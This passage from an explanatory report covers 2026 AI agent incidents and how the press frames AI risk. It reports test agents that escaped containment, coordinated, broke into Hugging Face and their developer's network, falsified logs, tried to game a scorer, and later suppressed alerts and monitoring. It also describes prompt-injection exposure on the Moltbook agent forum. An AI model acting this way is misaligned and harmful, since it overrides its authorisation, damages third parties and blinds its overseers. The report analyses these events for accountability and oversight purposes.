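The danger to users was real, however much of the drama people had staged. In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) used a language model to classify 228,684 posts and counted 18.28 per cent as harmful. Most of these fell into a "manipulative" category that 10a Labs admits may be too broad. The count of malicious posts, which a security expert also reviewed, is more reliable. These 3,378 posts, 1.48 per cent of the total, included attempts to steal passwords and to get agents to install untrusted software or run commands on their owners' machines. 10a Labs points out that such a post is equally dangerous whether a person or an agent wrote it. Manifestos against humanity made up only 0.43 per cent of posts before the shutdown, by Li's count.

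In the terms of the billing example, these problems came from access and deployment. Someone had left a database unprotected, and thousands of people had given an agent broad access to their computers and then sent it to read messages from strangers. The agents didn't need to be able to plot, or even to be particularly good at their jobs. A forum for humans with the same unprotected database would also have leaked email addresses, but its readers wouldn't have carried out instructions hidden in the posts.

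Capability still played a part. AI coding tools let Schlicht launch a site in days without anyone who understood its security, and OpenClaw was useful enough that people wanted to give it their passwords. Willison thought the value people were getting by "throwing caution to the wind" was hard to ignore. Testing what OpenClaw could do would have revealed little about the open database, but it might have helped predict how many people would take the risk.

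There is less evidence of actual loss than of exposure. Wiz showed what a thief could have taken from Moltbook but did not report any theft. However, Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, reported that within days researchers had found 14 fake add-ons for OpenClaw that posed as cryptocurrency tools and infected the computers of people who installed them.

### Was it a preview?

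Some people who accepted all this still thought Moltbook mattered as a first look at agents interacting in large numbers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it the first "agent ecology" to combine scale with the mess of the real world. He expected agents to trade with one another and to pay people for jobs. George Chalhoub of University College London told Nolan that the site deserved attention "as a warning, not a celebration", since agents would soon handle company systems and payments.

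Later studies partly support them. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from some 185,000 active agents. Activity and popularity were spread about as unevenly as in human online communities, and attention to posts faded in a similar way. Moltbook was therefore a large system with regular patterns, regardless of who started the famous threads.

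Moltbook was a poor preview of a machine society, however. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) looked for signs that agents were adapting to one another and found very few. Their writing changed only slightly over time, feedback from other agents had little effect on it, and no lasting leaders or shared points of reference emerged. Some of the site's scale also came from flooding. Four accounts, often commenting within seconds of one another, wrote about a third of the comments in Li's early data, nearly all of them on 5 February.

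The argument that Moltbook was a preview of later risks is strongest when it is about agents' exposure to malicious instructions. A single such instruction can reach thousands of agents even if they learn nothing from each other and form no community. Moltbook showed this months before agents run by AI laboratories broke into other organisations' systems.

### After the spectacle

Posting on the largest forums peaked on 7 February and then dropped sharply. On 10 March Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced that it was buying the site, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). Schlicht's team joined Meta's AI division. Steinberger had already gone to OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought Moltbook might be a passing fad but that OpenClaw was not, according to The Hans India's *Meta Acquires AI-Only Social Platform Moltbook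 to Boost Agentic AI Ambitions*. Vishal Shah, a Meta executive, praised the Moltbook team for creating a registry that ties agents to human owners.

Most agents on Moltbook still have no verified owner. Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026) found that the site listed 2.92 million agents on 1 October, of which 7.3 per cent were verified and linked to a person. In Exame's samples of posts, the ten busiest accounts wrote 6 per cent during the viral weeks and 52 per cent from June to September.

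Some writers still describe Moltbook as it appeared in January, although the activity there has since changed. Charles and Gherman (2026), in *Quand les réseaux sociaux n'ont même plus besoin de nous*, present it as a place where machines debate and form their own communities. In Exame's samples, the share of posts about consciousness and existence fell from 5.4 to 1.1 per cent, while the share about security and permissions doubled to 13.8 per cent. Some of September's most popular posts were about actions that stay in an agent's queue after it has lost permission to perform them, and about approvals that ought to expire.

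## How were the AI agent break-ins of 2026 interpreted?

On Moltbook, the main danger was that strangers could hijack other people's agents. In July 2026, by contrast, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into several organisations' computers with no human attacker behind them. The main victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers. By the end of August, OpenAI and a team of outside investigators had each published a long account of the break-ins. Much of the argument since then has been about what to blame.

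### What happened in July

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and bring back a string of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI wanted to know what its models could do, so it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Each agent should have worked alone and offline. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives roughly this sequence:

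- 12 May: during a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared internal service. Two weeks later an agent reaches the internet.
- Late May: a team at OpenAI notices some of this activity.
- 4 to 8 July: heavy use by agents knocks the service out. OpenAI repairs it and resumes testing, but the people leading the repair don't realise that agents have been using it to communicate. Agents soon set up a new message board.
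- 9 July: an agent gets into an application that somebody else is running on Modal, a cloud computing company.
- 10 to 13 July: agents break into Hugging Face, run code on dozens of its servers and obtain a limited amount of private data.
- 13 to 19 July: agents work their way into OpenAI's own network and gain full control of a research cluster.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who is responsible.
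- 19 to 21 July: an alert leads OpenAI to the agents. It tells Hugging Face, then the public.

OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. Neither Hugging Face nor the affected Modal customer had any part in the decision to run the test, so any harm the attack did to them was an externality.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated how many agents took part and tried to work out why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

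The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce flags without breaking into anything, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the flags. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scorer, whereas early reports said they were looking for answers.

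OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack did not raise their scores.

People who agreed about what happened still framed these events differently, in Entman's sense of framing. They differed most in the cause they named and the remedy they proposed.

| Reading | Cause | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capability | Agents can now find weaknesses, cooperate and get around controls | Better control of models, and slower or paused development |
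| Failed containment | OpenAI ran risky tests carelessly and missed warnings | Tighter security, court orders, financial penalties |
| Publicity | Companies gain when their products look powerful | Independent checks on what companies claim |
| Failed oversight | The company decides what outsiders can find out | Compulsory disclosure and independent investigation |

### Proof of dangerous capability

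The first reports treated the attack as news about what AI could do. On the day OpenAI admitted responsibility, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) called the attack the latest sign that capable models "can pose serious cybersecurity risks" even during research. OpenAI later described the attack as a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and expected many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon. Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, thought the warning "might be the last one we get".

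Good evidence supports this reading. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They divided up the work, and one of them sent out hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached results no agent could have reached alone, often because some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the logs of their actions, and succeeded in about 7 per cent of the transcripts examined. Every falsification the investigators saw was small, but people who monitor agents depend on those logs.

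The attack also complicates the chain from capability to consequence. In the billing example, the electricity supplier gave the agent a password, whereas OpenAI's agents obtained access that the company had tried to withhold. If an agent is capable enough to get its own access, withholding access is no longer a separate safeguard, and judging the agent by its capability makes more sense.

But the agents' capability was only part of what went wrong. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. As KQED put it, OpenAI had told the models to hack but had not told them "to leave the building". A test of hacking skill can't show whether an agent will use that skill against a third party.

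In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents' reasoning, published in August, makes the first claim hard to maintain. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, but gave the goal of finding a solution as a reason to continue. Another agent judged the activity malicious and did not take part, according to an excerpt in the investigators' LessWrong version of their report. A capability score would not have shown this difference in what agents in the same test would do.

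OpenAI's remedies addressed both problems. It locked away the model that had led the attack, delayed its most advanced training runs, and promised stricter alignment requirements, which check that a model pursues what its developers intend. It also accepted that it might have to pace the growth of capabilities so that safeguards could keep up. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubted that better security alone would prevent a repeat. OpenAI gave them another reason for doubt in October, when it reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

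### A failure of containment and management

Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face hack. He dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok". He said the attack was "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that put growth and speed ahead of safety, and it was one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He calls the company a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers the public. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from its risky practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

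OpenAI's own timeline supports much of this. The company's agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and someone there had noticed. The people who repaired the service after it failed in July didn't know what their colleagues had seen, and restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own. By the time OpenAI's alert went off on 19 July, agents had spent about six days attacking OpenAI's internal network.

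The impossible tasks were a management problem too. Wijk and colleagues point out that the developers of ExploitGym included them unintentionally, because it can be hard to tell whether a flaw in a program is exploitable. But OpenAI kept running highly persistent agents on the tasks even though it had results showing that no model had ever solved 198 of them. Removing those 198, or rewarding agents for reporting that a task looked impossible, might have prevented much of the trouble without making any model less capable.

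But "predictable" is too strong a word for the whole episode. By July OpenAI had reason to expect that agents would get online again, but less reason to expect that hundreds of them would organise an attack on another company. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called the attack "very weird and unprecedented", and it surprised Cotra, whose job is to study such risks.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singled out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. If so, OpenAI's culture can't be the only cause, but this is a weak defence because a whole industry can be careless.

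Bonta's case also depends on capability more than his remark about science fiction suggests. He describes the models as "highly capable and increasingly powerful" and cites OpenAI's own finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A company can be negligent if it tests a more capable model in an environment that was adequate for earlier ones, so a court deciding whether OpenAI took enough care will have to consider what its agents could do.

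OpenAI preferred to say that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. That description suits the company, since poor security would be its own fault while alignment is an unsolved problem for the whole field. It is also probably true, because many agents continued the attack after noting that it was out of bounds.

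### Was it good publicity?

People who remember GPT-2 may suspect that a frightening announcement is partly an advertisement. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, had already called agentic AI partly a marketing strategy for finding buyers for expensive systems (Digital Watch's *Delegated decisions, amplified risks*). At a Harvard panel after the attack, Jeff Dunn of the Digital Trust Council said that an evaluation nobody has validated or audited is "just a marketing stunt" (Harvard Gazette's *Who's in charge here?*). Neither claimed that OpenAI had staged or exaggerated the break-in. But a sceptic might draw on their remarks to argue that, because companies need customers and investors, outsiders should check any claim that makes a product look powerful, even when the company is admitting that something went wrong.

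Parts of OpenAI's account do present its models favorably, and could impress readers as well as alarm them. OpenAI describes its models as "powerful, persistent, and collaborative", and gives the capabilities of its forthcoming Astra model as a separate reason for new safeguards.

Publicity does not explain the attack itself. Hugging Face announced the intrusion five days before OpenAI did and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The outside investigators read transcripts that showed OpenAI's agents cheating, falsifying logs and misunderstanding how the test was scored. A company planning to list its shares would want to look powerful, but would hardly want a state to ask a court to take away its profits. There is more reason to be suspicious of how companies describe such incidents than to doubt that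 they happened.

### Who gets to investigate?

Other officials objected more to how little outsiders could find out from OpenAI than to what the agents had done. On 3 August Brenna Bird, the attorney general of Iowa, led 15 states in condemning the company's "complete lack of oversight and transparency" (Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026)). Deccan Chronicle's *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* reported that the states also told OpenAI to stop the testing that had led to the attack. OpenAI promised to send the authorities a technical report.

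Alabama followed with a subpoena. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced it on 24 August, two days before the reports came out. The headline referred to a "Massive Artificial Intelligence Data Breach", which overstates what is known, since OpenAI describes the private data taken from Hugging Face as limited.

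The outside investigation was more open than usual for the industry. OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and when the investigators said their data were incomplete, it invited them back and gave them more. The investigators took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. Their report was 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

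But OpenAI set the terms. It chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any information that wasn't already public. The terms excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later takeover of OpenAI's own cluster, the company's response and its planned fixes. Those parts would show whether Bonta is right about mismanagement, and the public knows about them mostly from OpenAI.

Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and nothing suggests that they hid anything important, but unlike air-accident investigators, they depend on companies to invite them.

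A commenter on LessWrong made much the same comparison, asking for the kind of access that America's National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. If companies refused, the commenter wanted a law to compel them to grant access after sufficiently severe incidents. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of agents' misbehaviour. Investigators would check, for example, whether a particular training run had rewarded the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. The investigations could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

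Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face who declined to discuss the attack, worried at the Harvard panel about leaving such work to a short list of approved organisations. He wanted the public to be able to report faults, and suggested that the government might free companies from liability if they fixed a reported fault within 60 days. He also wanted evaluations to measure a system's effects on people as well as its behaviour.

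Earlier disclosure might have prevented the July attack. If OpenAI had been required to report its agents' escapes in May, somebody would have had to write down what had happened and what it meant, and the people who restarted the tests in July might have read it. Poor oversight did not cause the attack, and an investigation in August, however good, could not have prevented it.

### Should people trust agents with their information?

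On 22 October Whittaker debated Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, in San Francisco. Open to Debate (2026), which organised the event with the Masters of Scale Summit, asked whether people should stop trusting AI agents with their information. The speakers argued about access, and neither mentioned the Hugging Face attack in an opening statement.

Whittaker gave the example of an agent arranging a birthday party. It needs access to its owner's contacts, calendar, credit card and browser, and perhaps the group's Signal messages. It acts without asking at every step and, like the agents on Moltbook, is open to prompt injection. She mentioned a 2025 experiment in which 11 per cent of such attacks succeeded against one of Anthropic's agents, even with its safeguards on. Newer agents may do better. She didn't oppose agents as such, but thought that trust should follow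 verification, as it does when outsiders inspect Signal's code.

Chilson replied that agents let ordinary people delegate chores that only the rich could hand over before. He argued that companies had spent twenty years using people's data to sell advertising, whereas an agent uses the data for its owner. An agent can even protect privacy, he said, because it can read the privacy policies that people find boring. That day he had used a six-word prompt to have Meta's agent, Muse, remove him from the records of five large data brokers.

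Chilson's case is strongest when the person who takes the risk also gets the benefit. It is weaker for the party guests, who wrote their messages to a friend and may never learn that the friend's agent, and possibly the company that runs it, can read them. Chilson's opening statement weighed the owner's convenience against the owner's privacy and left out the guests.

The audience vote is weak evidence because voters chose whether to take part. Open to Debate's *AI in Higher Ed* (2026) explains that the organisers pooled votes from Substack, YouTube, social media and their own website. One commenter on the debate, a Signal user, declared himself "100% in Meredith's camp".

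### Pace or accountability?

By November, state attorneys general were asking who should be held responsible for the attack, while many technologists were still arguing about how dangerous agents were becoming and whether to stop training more capable ones.

Two days after Bonta sued, International Business Times UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had warned that rogue agents could take over the internet. On 21 November, Constantin's *DealBook AGI panel* (2026) reported that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, had called for a pause in training the most advanced models. Max Hodak, a neurotechnology entrepreneur, objected that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". He was judging the remedy by its consequences, which he thought would affect everyone.

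The legal cases are more directly about accountability. Before Bonta's suit, at least eight states had sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms children and gives adults dangerous advice, so the attack did not displace everyday harms in the courts. But attorneys general sue on behalf of the public, and the remedies the Associated Press listed in the California case do not include compensation for Hugging Face. Its chief executive had said in July that he believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent".

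Criminals' use of AI agents changed the debate again. On 13 November the FBI warned that criminals had been using ARTEX, a free AI tool for testing computer security, to attack banks, governments and technology companies since at least August. Three days later Google described an attack that *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reported as the first to be fully automated. It was another milestone, although the methods were mostly familiar. *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (ETV Bharat, 2026) noted that criminals still relied on stolen passwords and outdated systems. The agents made them faster and let people with little technical skill join in.

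According to enikos.gr's *Κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, the Washington Post argued that people were to blame for both the criminal attacks and the one on Hugging Face. In a version of the distraction hypothesis, it said that worry about machines with their own goals distracts from the danger of people using capable software against one another. This argument fits the criminal attacks well, but it fits the Hugging Face attack less well because the people who set the test that led to it had not chosen the victim and did not know about the attack until it was over.

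The victims of the criminal attacks are easier to count. According to the FBI, hackers using ARTEX stole the personal details of about 67,000 people from financial institutions in South Korea. ARTEX connects hacking software to models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, so the hackers, the tool's developer and the company that made the model may all share some responsibility. The developer removed ARTEX from the code-sharing site GitHub in October, after criminals had used it for at least two months.

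## Which AI risks does the news report, and who sets the emphasis?

Most people who know about Moltbook or the Hugging Face attack probably learned of them from the news. Researchers who count AI news stories have found that reports of harm are mostly about the economy and deliberate misuse, and seldom about people relying on AI too much. But these counts end in 2024, before agents were in wide use. Two studies of which experts and companies journalists consult are older, dating from 2018 and 2019.

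### What the press reported from 2022 to 2024

To find out which risks reach readers, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected 31,252 English-language articles about AI. They came from 115 outlets in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, and appeared between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, for three steps:

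1. picking out the articles that described at least one effect of an AI system, good or bad, on people, organisations or society;
2. summarizing each negative effect in a sentence;
3. assigning each summary to one of seven types of risk, taken from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier classifications.

The first step comes closest to separating capability from consequences. GPT-4o found some effect in 67 per cent of the articles and a negative one in 40 per cent, which would mean that a third of AI coverage described systems without mentioning their effects on anyone. The true share is probably smaller, because the researchers found an effect in 77 per cent of the 300 random articles they read themselves. However, an article needed to mention only one effect to count, so a story about a record would be included if its last paragraph mentioned jobs.

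The table covers the 12,385 articles that reported a negative effect. Many reported more than one type of risk, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent. The overall figures combine the study's counts for the six countries.

| Type of risk | Examples | All articles | Highest country | Lowest country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | Job losses, concentrated power, energy use | 36.1% | South Africa, 44.7% | Israel, 25.2% |
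| Malicious use | Disinformation, cyberattacks, fraud | 33.1% | Australia, 38.7% | US, 31.1% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | Biased decisions, hateful content | 20.1% | Israel, 25.9% | India, 15.5% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | Dangerous capabilities, unreliable systems | 19.1% | Israel, 21.4% | Australia, 14.4% |
| Misinformation | False answers from chatbots | 19.0% | Australia, 21.9% | Israel, 15.4% |
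| Privacy and security | Leaked data, systems open to attack | 14.9% | Israel, 18.8% | US, 14.4% |
| Human–computer interaction | Overreliance, loss of autonomy | 9.3% | UK, 10.9% | Israel, 6.4% |

Socioeconomic harm is the most reported risk overall only because American outlets published 64 per cent of the articles. Malicious use ranks first in Britain, India, Australia and Israel, and outside the United States as a whole it leads socioeconomic harm by 37 per cent to 34.

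Socioeconomic harm also has a larger share because the category is very broad. It includes job losses, the copying of artists' work, races between developers, weak regulation and the energy that data centres use. The safety category's 19 per cent combines two opposite complaints, that AI is dangerously capable and that it isn't capable enough to be reliable.

The differences between countries were statistically significant for every type of risk except privacy and security. But the samples for the smaller countries reflect particular newsrooms as much as national concerns. One outlet, the Daily Maverick, published 148 of the 206 South African articles, and the Jerusalem Post published 190 of the 266 Israeli ones. Allaham and colleagues suggest that South Africa's interest in socioeconomic harm may reflect the importance of social justice there, but it may equally reflect the interests of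 the Daily Maverick's editors.

### Left and right in the American press

Allaham and colleagues also compared the American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Right-leaning outlets reported discrimination or toxic content in 36 per cent of their articles about harm, against 25 per cent for left-leaning outlets. Right-leaning outlets also wrote more about malicious use (43 per cent against 36) and less about socioeconomic harm (26 per cent against 37).

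Right-leaning and left-leaning outlets both covered discrimination, but they focused on different victims. Right-leaning outlets complained that ChatGPT was biased against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour, and about a woman who was wrongly arrested while eight months pregnant because facial recognition had misidentified her. Right-leaning outlets also worried that governments would misuse AI to suppress conservative views, while left-leaning outlets worried that AI would spread far-right views.

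In the safety category, left-leaning outlets tended to write about too little capability, such as unreliable systems or safeguards that were easy to break, whereas right-leaning outlets concentrated on too much, such as AI that might escape control or wipe out humanity. These descriptions rest on selected examples, since the researchers counted the types of risk but not how outlets presented them.

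Political leaning is also hard to separate from the kind of publication. Forbes, Fortune and Fox Business supplied more than nine-tenths of the articles in the "right-center" group, which had the highest share of socioeconomic harm, at 40 per cent. Business outlets would presumably write about jobs and markets whatever their politics. About a quarter of the right-leaning articles came from NewsBusters, a site that aims to expose liberal bias in the media, which helps explain why the group often accused AI of liberal bias.

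### What the count leaves out

Allaham and colleagues found 178,172 suitable links but could retrieve only 17.5 per cent of the articles. The rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls and sign-up pages. Long investigations are often paywalled, so the sample may understate the harms that took the most work to uncover. But it could instead overstate harms, because the researchers excluded websites that distribute press releases and took nine of their 40 search terms from reports of AI failures.

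GPT-4o classified risks fairly accurately, with an average F1 score of 0.90 out of 1. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of true cases it found. The model scored worst on human–computer interaction, at 0.76, so the figure for that category, which is the lowest in the table, is also one of the least certain.

Neither Allaham and colleagues nor Anthis and colleagues measured coverage of AI agents separately or divided it into stories about capability and consequences. The seven categories would be awkward for making that division. Criminals' use of ARTEX would clearly count as malicious use. The July break-ins, which had no human attacker, would probably count as a safety failure, and a story about them would get that label whether it focused mainly on the agents' skill or on the companies they attacked.

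### Narratives and topics

In October 2024 Fabrizio Gilardi and four colleagues distinguished four narratives about generative AI in the journal Nature Human Behaviour. According to Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes* (2024), a summary from the university of one of the co-authors, these are:

- Existential risk: future systems could escape human control, with catastrophic results that might include extinction.
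- Effective accelerationism: developers should move fast, because AI can solve global problems and its risks are minimal.
- Immediate societal risks: deepfakes, environmental damage and unequal access to AI should come before speculation about the distant future.
- Balanced risks: governments should deal with both immediate and existential risks.

People who tell the first two stories largely agree about capability. Both groups expect AI to become enormously powerful, but they disagree about what will follow, so news of a record can encourage either group. The third story doesn't depend on any forecast of capability.

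Gilardi and colleagues also found that 46 per cent of articles about generative AI were negative and that the positive share had fallen. They worried that dominant narratives could steer research and policy away from less publicized concerns. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) rejects one version of that worry, that talk of existential risk draws attention away from immediate harms.

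In a broader study, Anthis and colleagues interviewed AI professionals and analysed 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts. They began with word embeddings, which represent each word as a point in a space where words with similar uses lie close together. An algorithm then found a much smaller set of points that could be combined to approximate all the others. The researchers treated each point in this smaller set as a topic and named it after the nearest words. For example, the topic they called "Job Replacement" lies near "machines", "replace" and "displacing".

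Newspapers wrote relatively more about the components of AI systems, such as smart-home devices, while Twitter users wrote relatively more about issues, such as European law. This would make sense if many newspaper stories come from product news. But a topic is not a frame in Entman's sense, because it doesn't include a cause or a remedy. For example, a story on the GPT-4 topic could cover the model's exam results or pupils who cheat with it. Anthis and colleagues call the topics building blocks that people can combine in many ways.

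### Method, mind and morality

Interviews with people who work in AI show how they combine those elements. Anthis and colleagues held 30 interviews in 2021 and 27 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and identified three debates.

In the debate about method, people disagree on whether AI should follow rules that human experts design, or learn from data and develop new abilities as developers add computing power. In the debate about mind, they disagree on whether an AI system is a tool or something closer to a coworker. In the debate about morality, some people want to slow AI down because of its risks and others want to speed it up because of its benefits. Participants who engaged with moral questions tended to emphasize only the risks or only the benefits.

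The first two debates affect whom people hold responsible. If a system learns from data, a developer can blame the data for the system's behavior, as many participants did. One of them, a developer himself, thought that his colleagues could not simply ignore the problem and blame the data. Another participant, who sold customer-service chatbots, described AI as many layers of other people's work, so that nobody understood the whole or was accountable for it. A third agreed that many people shared responsibility, but argued that only developers who knew the data could remove a bias.

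Calling AI a tool usually moves the blame to whoever uses it. One participant said the same methods could help the Chinese government track dissidents or help biologists count whales, and concluded that the methods had no moral component. Another had served on a large international organisation's AI ethics committee, which broke up without agreeing on any standard. He blamed colleagues who were frustrated that they couldn't make the AI itself a moral agent.

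Both arguments are weaker than they look. Developers choose the data, and a company that sells a tool knows something about its likely uses. One participant acted on such knowledge when he talked a government out of hiring his company to automate decisions about university scholarships. People more readily think of agents as coworkers, which may make it easier for companies to talk about what the agent decided and leave out who gave it access.

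Anthis and colleagues also suggest how a warning about consequences can turn into news about capability. Someone argues that governments need to regulate the industry strictly because superintelligence is coming. As the message spreads, people drop the call for regulation, and investors hear only that superintelligence is coming. The paper's example is Sam Altman, who has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of slowing AI down, with a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. This is one anecdote, and the researchers did not measure how often the call for regulation gets dropped.

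### Who supplies the stories?

*An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study by Brennen, Nielsen and Philip Howard, examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about companies' new products, announcements or initiatives, from running shoes to sex robots, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). One article in eight mentioned Elon Musk. A third of the sources came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. Journalists seldom asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem a company wanted to solve.

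Even the academics in the news often had ties to companies. In *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019) counted how often 114 news outlets mentioned the most cited academic AI researchers in Britain and the United States, 150 from each country.

| Researchers with industry ties | Number out of 150 | Share of academic citations | Share of news mentions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
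| UK | 20 | 15.0% | 56.6% |
| US | 29 | 19.3% | 71.9% |

These figures depend on very few people. Twelve researchers received 64 per cent of all mentions, and nine of them had strong industry ties. More than half of the researchers in each country were never mentioned. The figures also don't prove that joining a company makes a researcher famous, because companies may hire researchers who are already famous.

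Still, interviews with British technology journalists suggest why companies have an advantage. One estimated getting at least one email a day that mentioned AI. Some regularly wrote stories from press releases, and some reused quotations from other outlets, so a researcher who appeared in one article was likely to appear in several. Journalists at tabloids and online outlets often had to meet web traffic targets. A product launch is ideal for a reporter with an hour to write a story, since it comes with a date, a spokesperson and often a benchmark score for the headline. An investigation like ProPublica's into COMPAS takes far more work.

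Sources may also influence what a reporter emphasizes. Anthis and colleagues cite 1994 research by Wanda Orlikowski and Debra Gash, who found that technologists tended to judge a new system by technical measures, while its users thought about how it fitted into their work. A reporter who interviews only technologists is therefore likely to hear more about capability.

The newer studies only partly test these findings. Coverage seems to have become more critical. Allaham and colleagues found a negative effect in two out of five articles, and Gilardi and colleagues found many negative articles. But critical articles can still rely on industry sources. Many stories about extinction quote the heads of AI companies, and much of what the public knows about the Hugging Face attack comes from OpenAI.

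The British study found that in 2018 right-leaning outlets emphasized economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones emphasized ethics, including discrimination and privacy. That divide may not have lasted. Allaham and colleagues cite a 2023 study of British headlines by Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins that found no evidence of strong polarization.

Job losses and concentrated power are diffuse harms rather than dated events, yet they belong to the most reported category. One reason may be that strikes, redundancies and lawsuits give reporters an occasion to write about them. The Hollywood strike of 2023, for example, formed its own topic in the newspapers that Anthis and colleagues analysed. Overreliance on AI rarely produces such events, and the press reported it least. A security breach is an event that reporters can easily cover, so agents' failures may get more coverage than slower harms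 that affect more people.

### Journalists as investigators, and the records built on their work

News coverage is also one of the main ways people learn about harm. Allaham and colleagues give the examples of COMPAS and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly with the help of an algorithm that scored their risk. They argue that journalists are independent of the companies they report on and can uncover effects those companies would prefer not to publicize. Other researchers they cite want journalists to take part in outside audits of AI systems, partly because journalists have access to the affected communities.

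Incident databases, which collect reports of harm and failure so that developers and governments can learn from them, also draw on news reports. The AI Incident Database takes many of its sources from newspapers, and the OECD AI Incidents Monitor uses news coverage too. Allaham and colleagues collected 2,724 articles about 529 incidents in the AI Incident Database, or about five per incident.

The contents of a database built from news reports depend on what the press covers. If twice as many reporters start covering AI, the number of recorded incidents may rise even if AI does no more harm than before. A country with few technology reporters may look safe. The database might also miss the 900 households in the billing example unless one of them contacted a reporter.

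Researchers therefore cannot use these databases alone to check whether the press exaggerates or neglects a risk, because the records and the coverage would share the same gaps. They would need to compare the databases with evidence collected independently of the press, such as insurance claims, complaints to regulators, or reports that companies must file.

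## Does framing change which risks people worry about?

Counts of news stories can't show whether the stories change anyone's mind. The distraction hypothesis assumes that they do, and it makes two claims. The first, about the public, is that people who hear about extinction worry less about biased algorithms or lost jobs. The second, about institutions, is that warnings of catastrophe take money, legislation and experts' time away from present harms.

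The claim about the public and the claim about institutions could each be true without the other. For example, a parliament might spend a year on extinction risk while voters kept worrying about their jobs. Researchers have tested the claim about the public in experiments, and the results mostly go against it. The evidence for the claim about institutions is much less rigorous.

### Five headlines and three ratings

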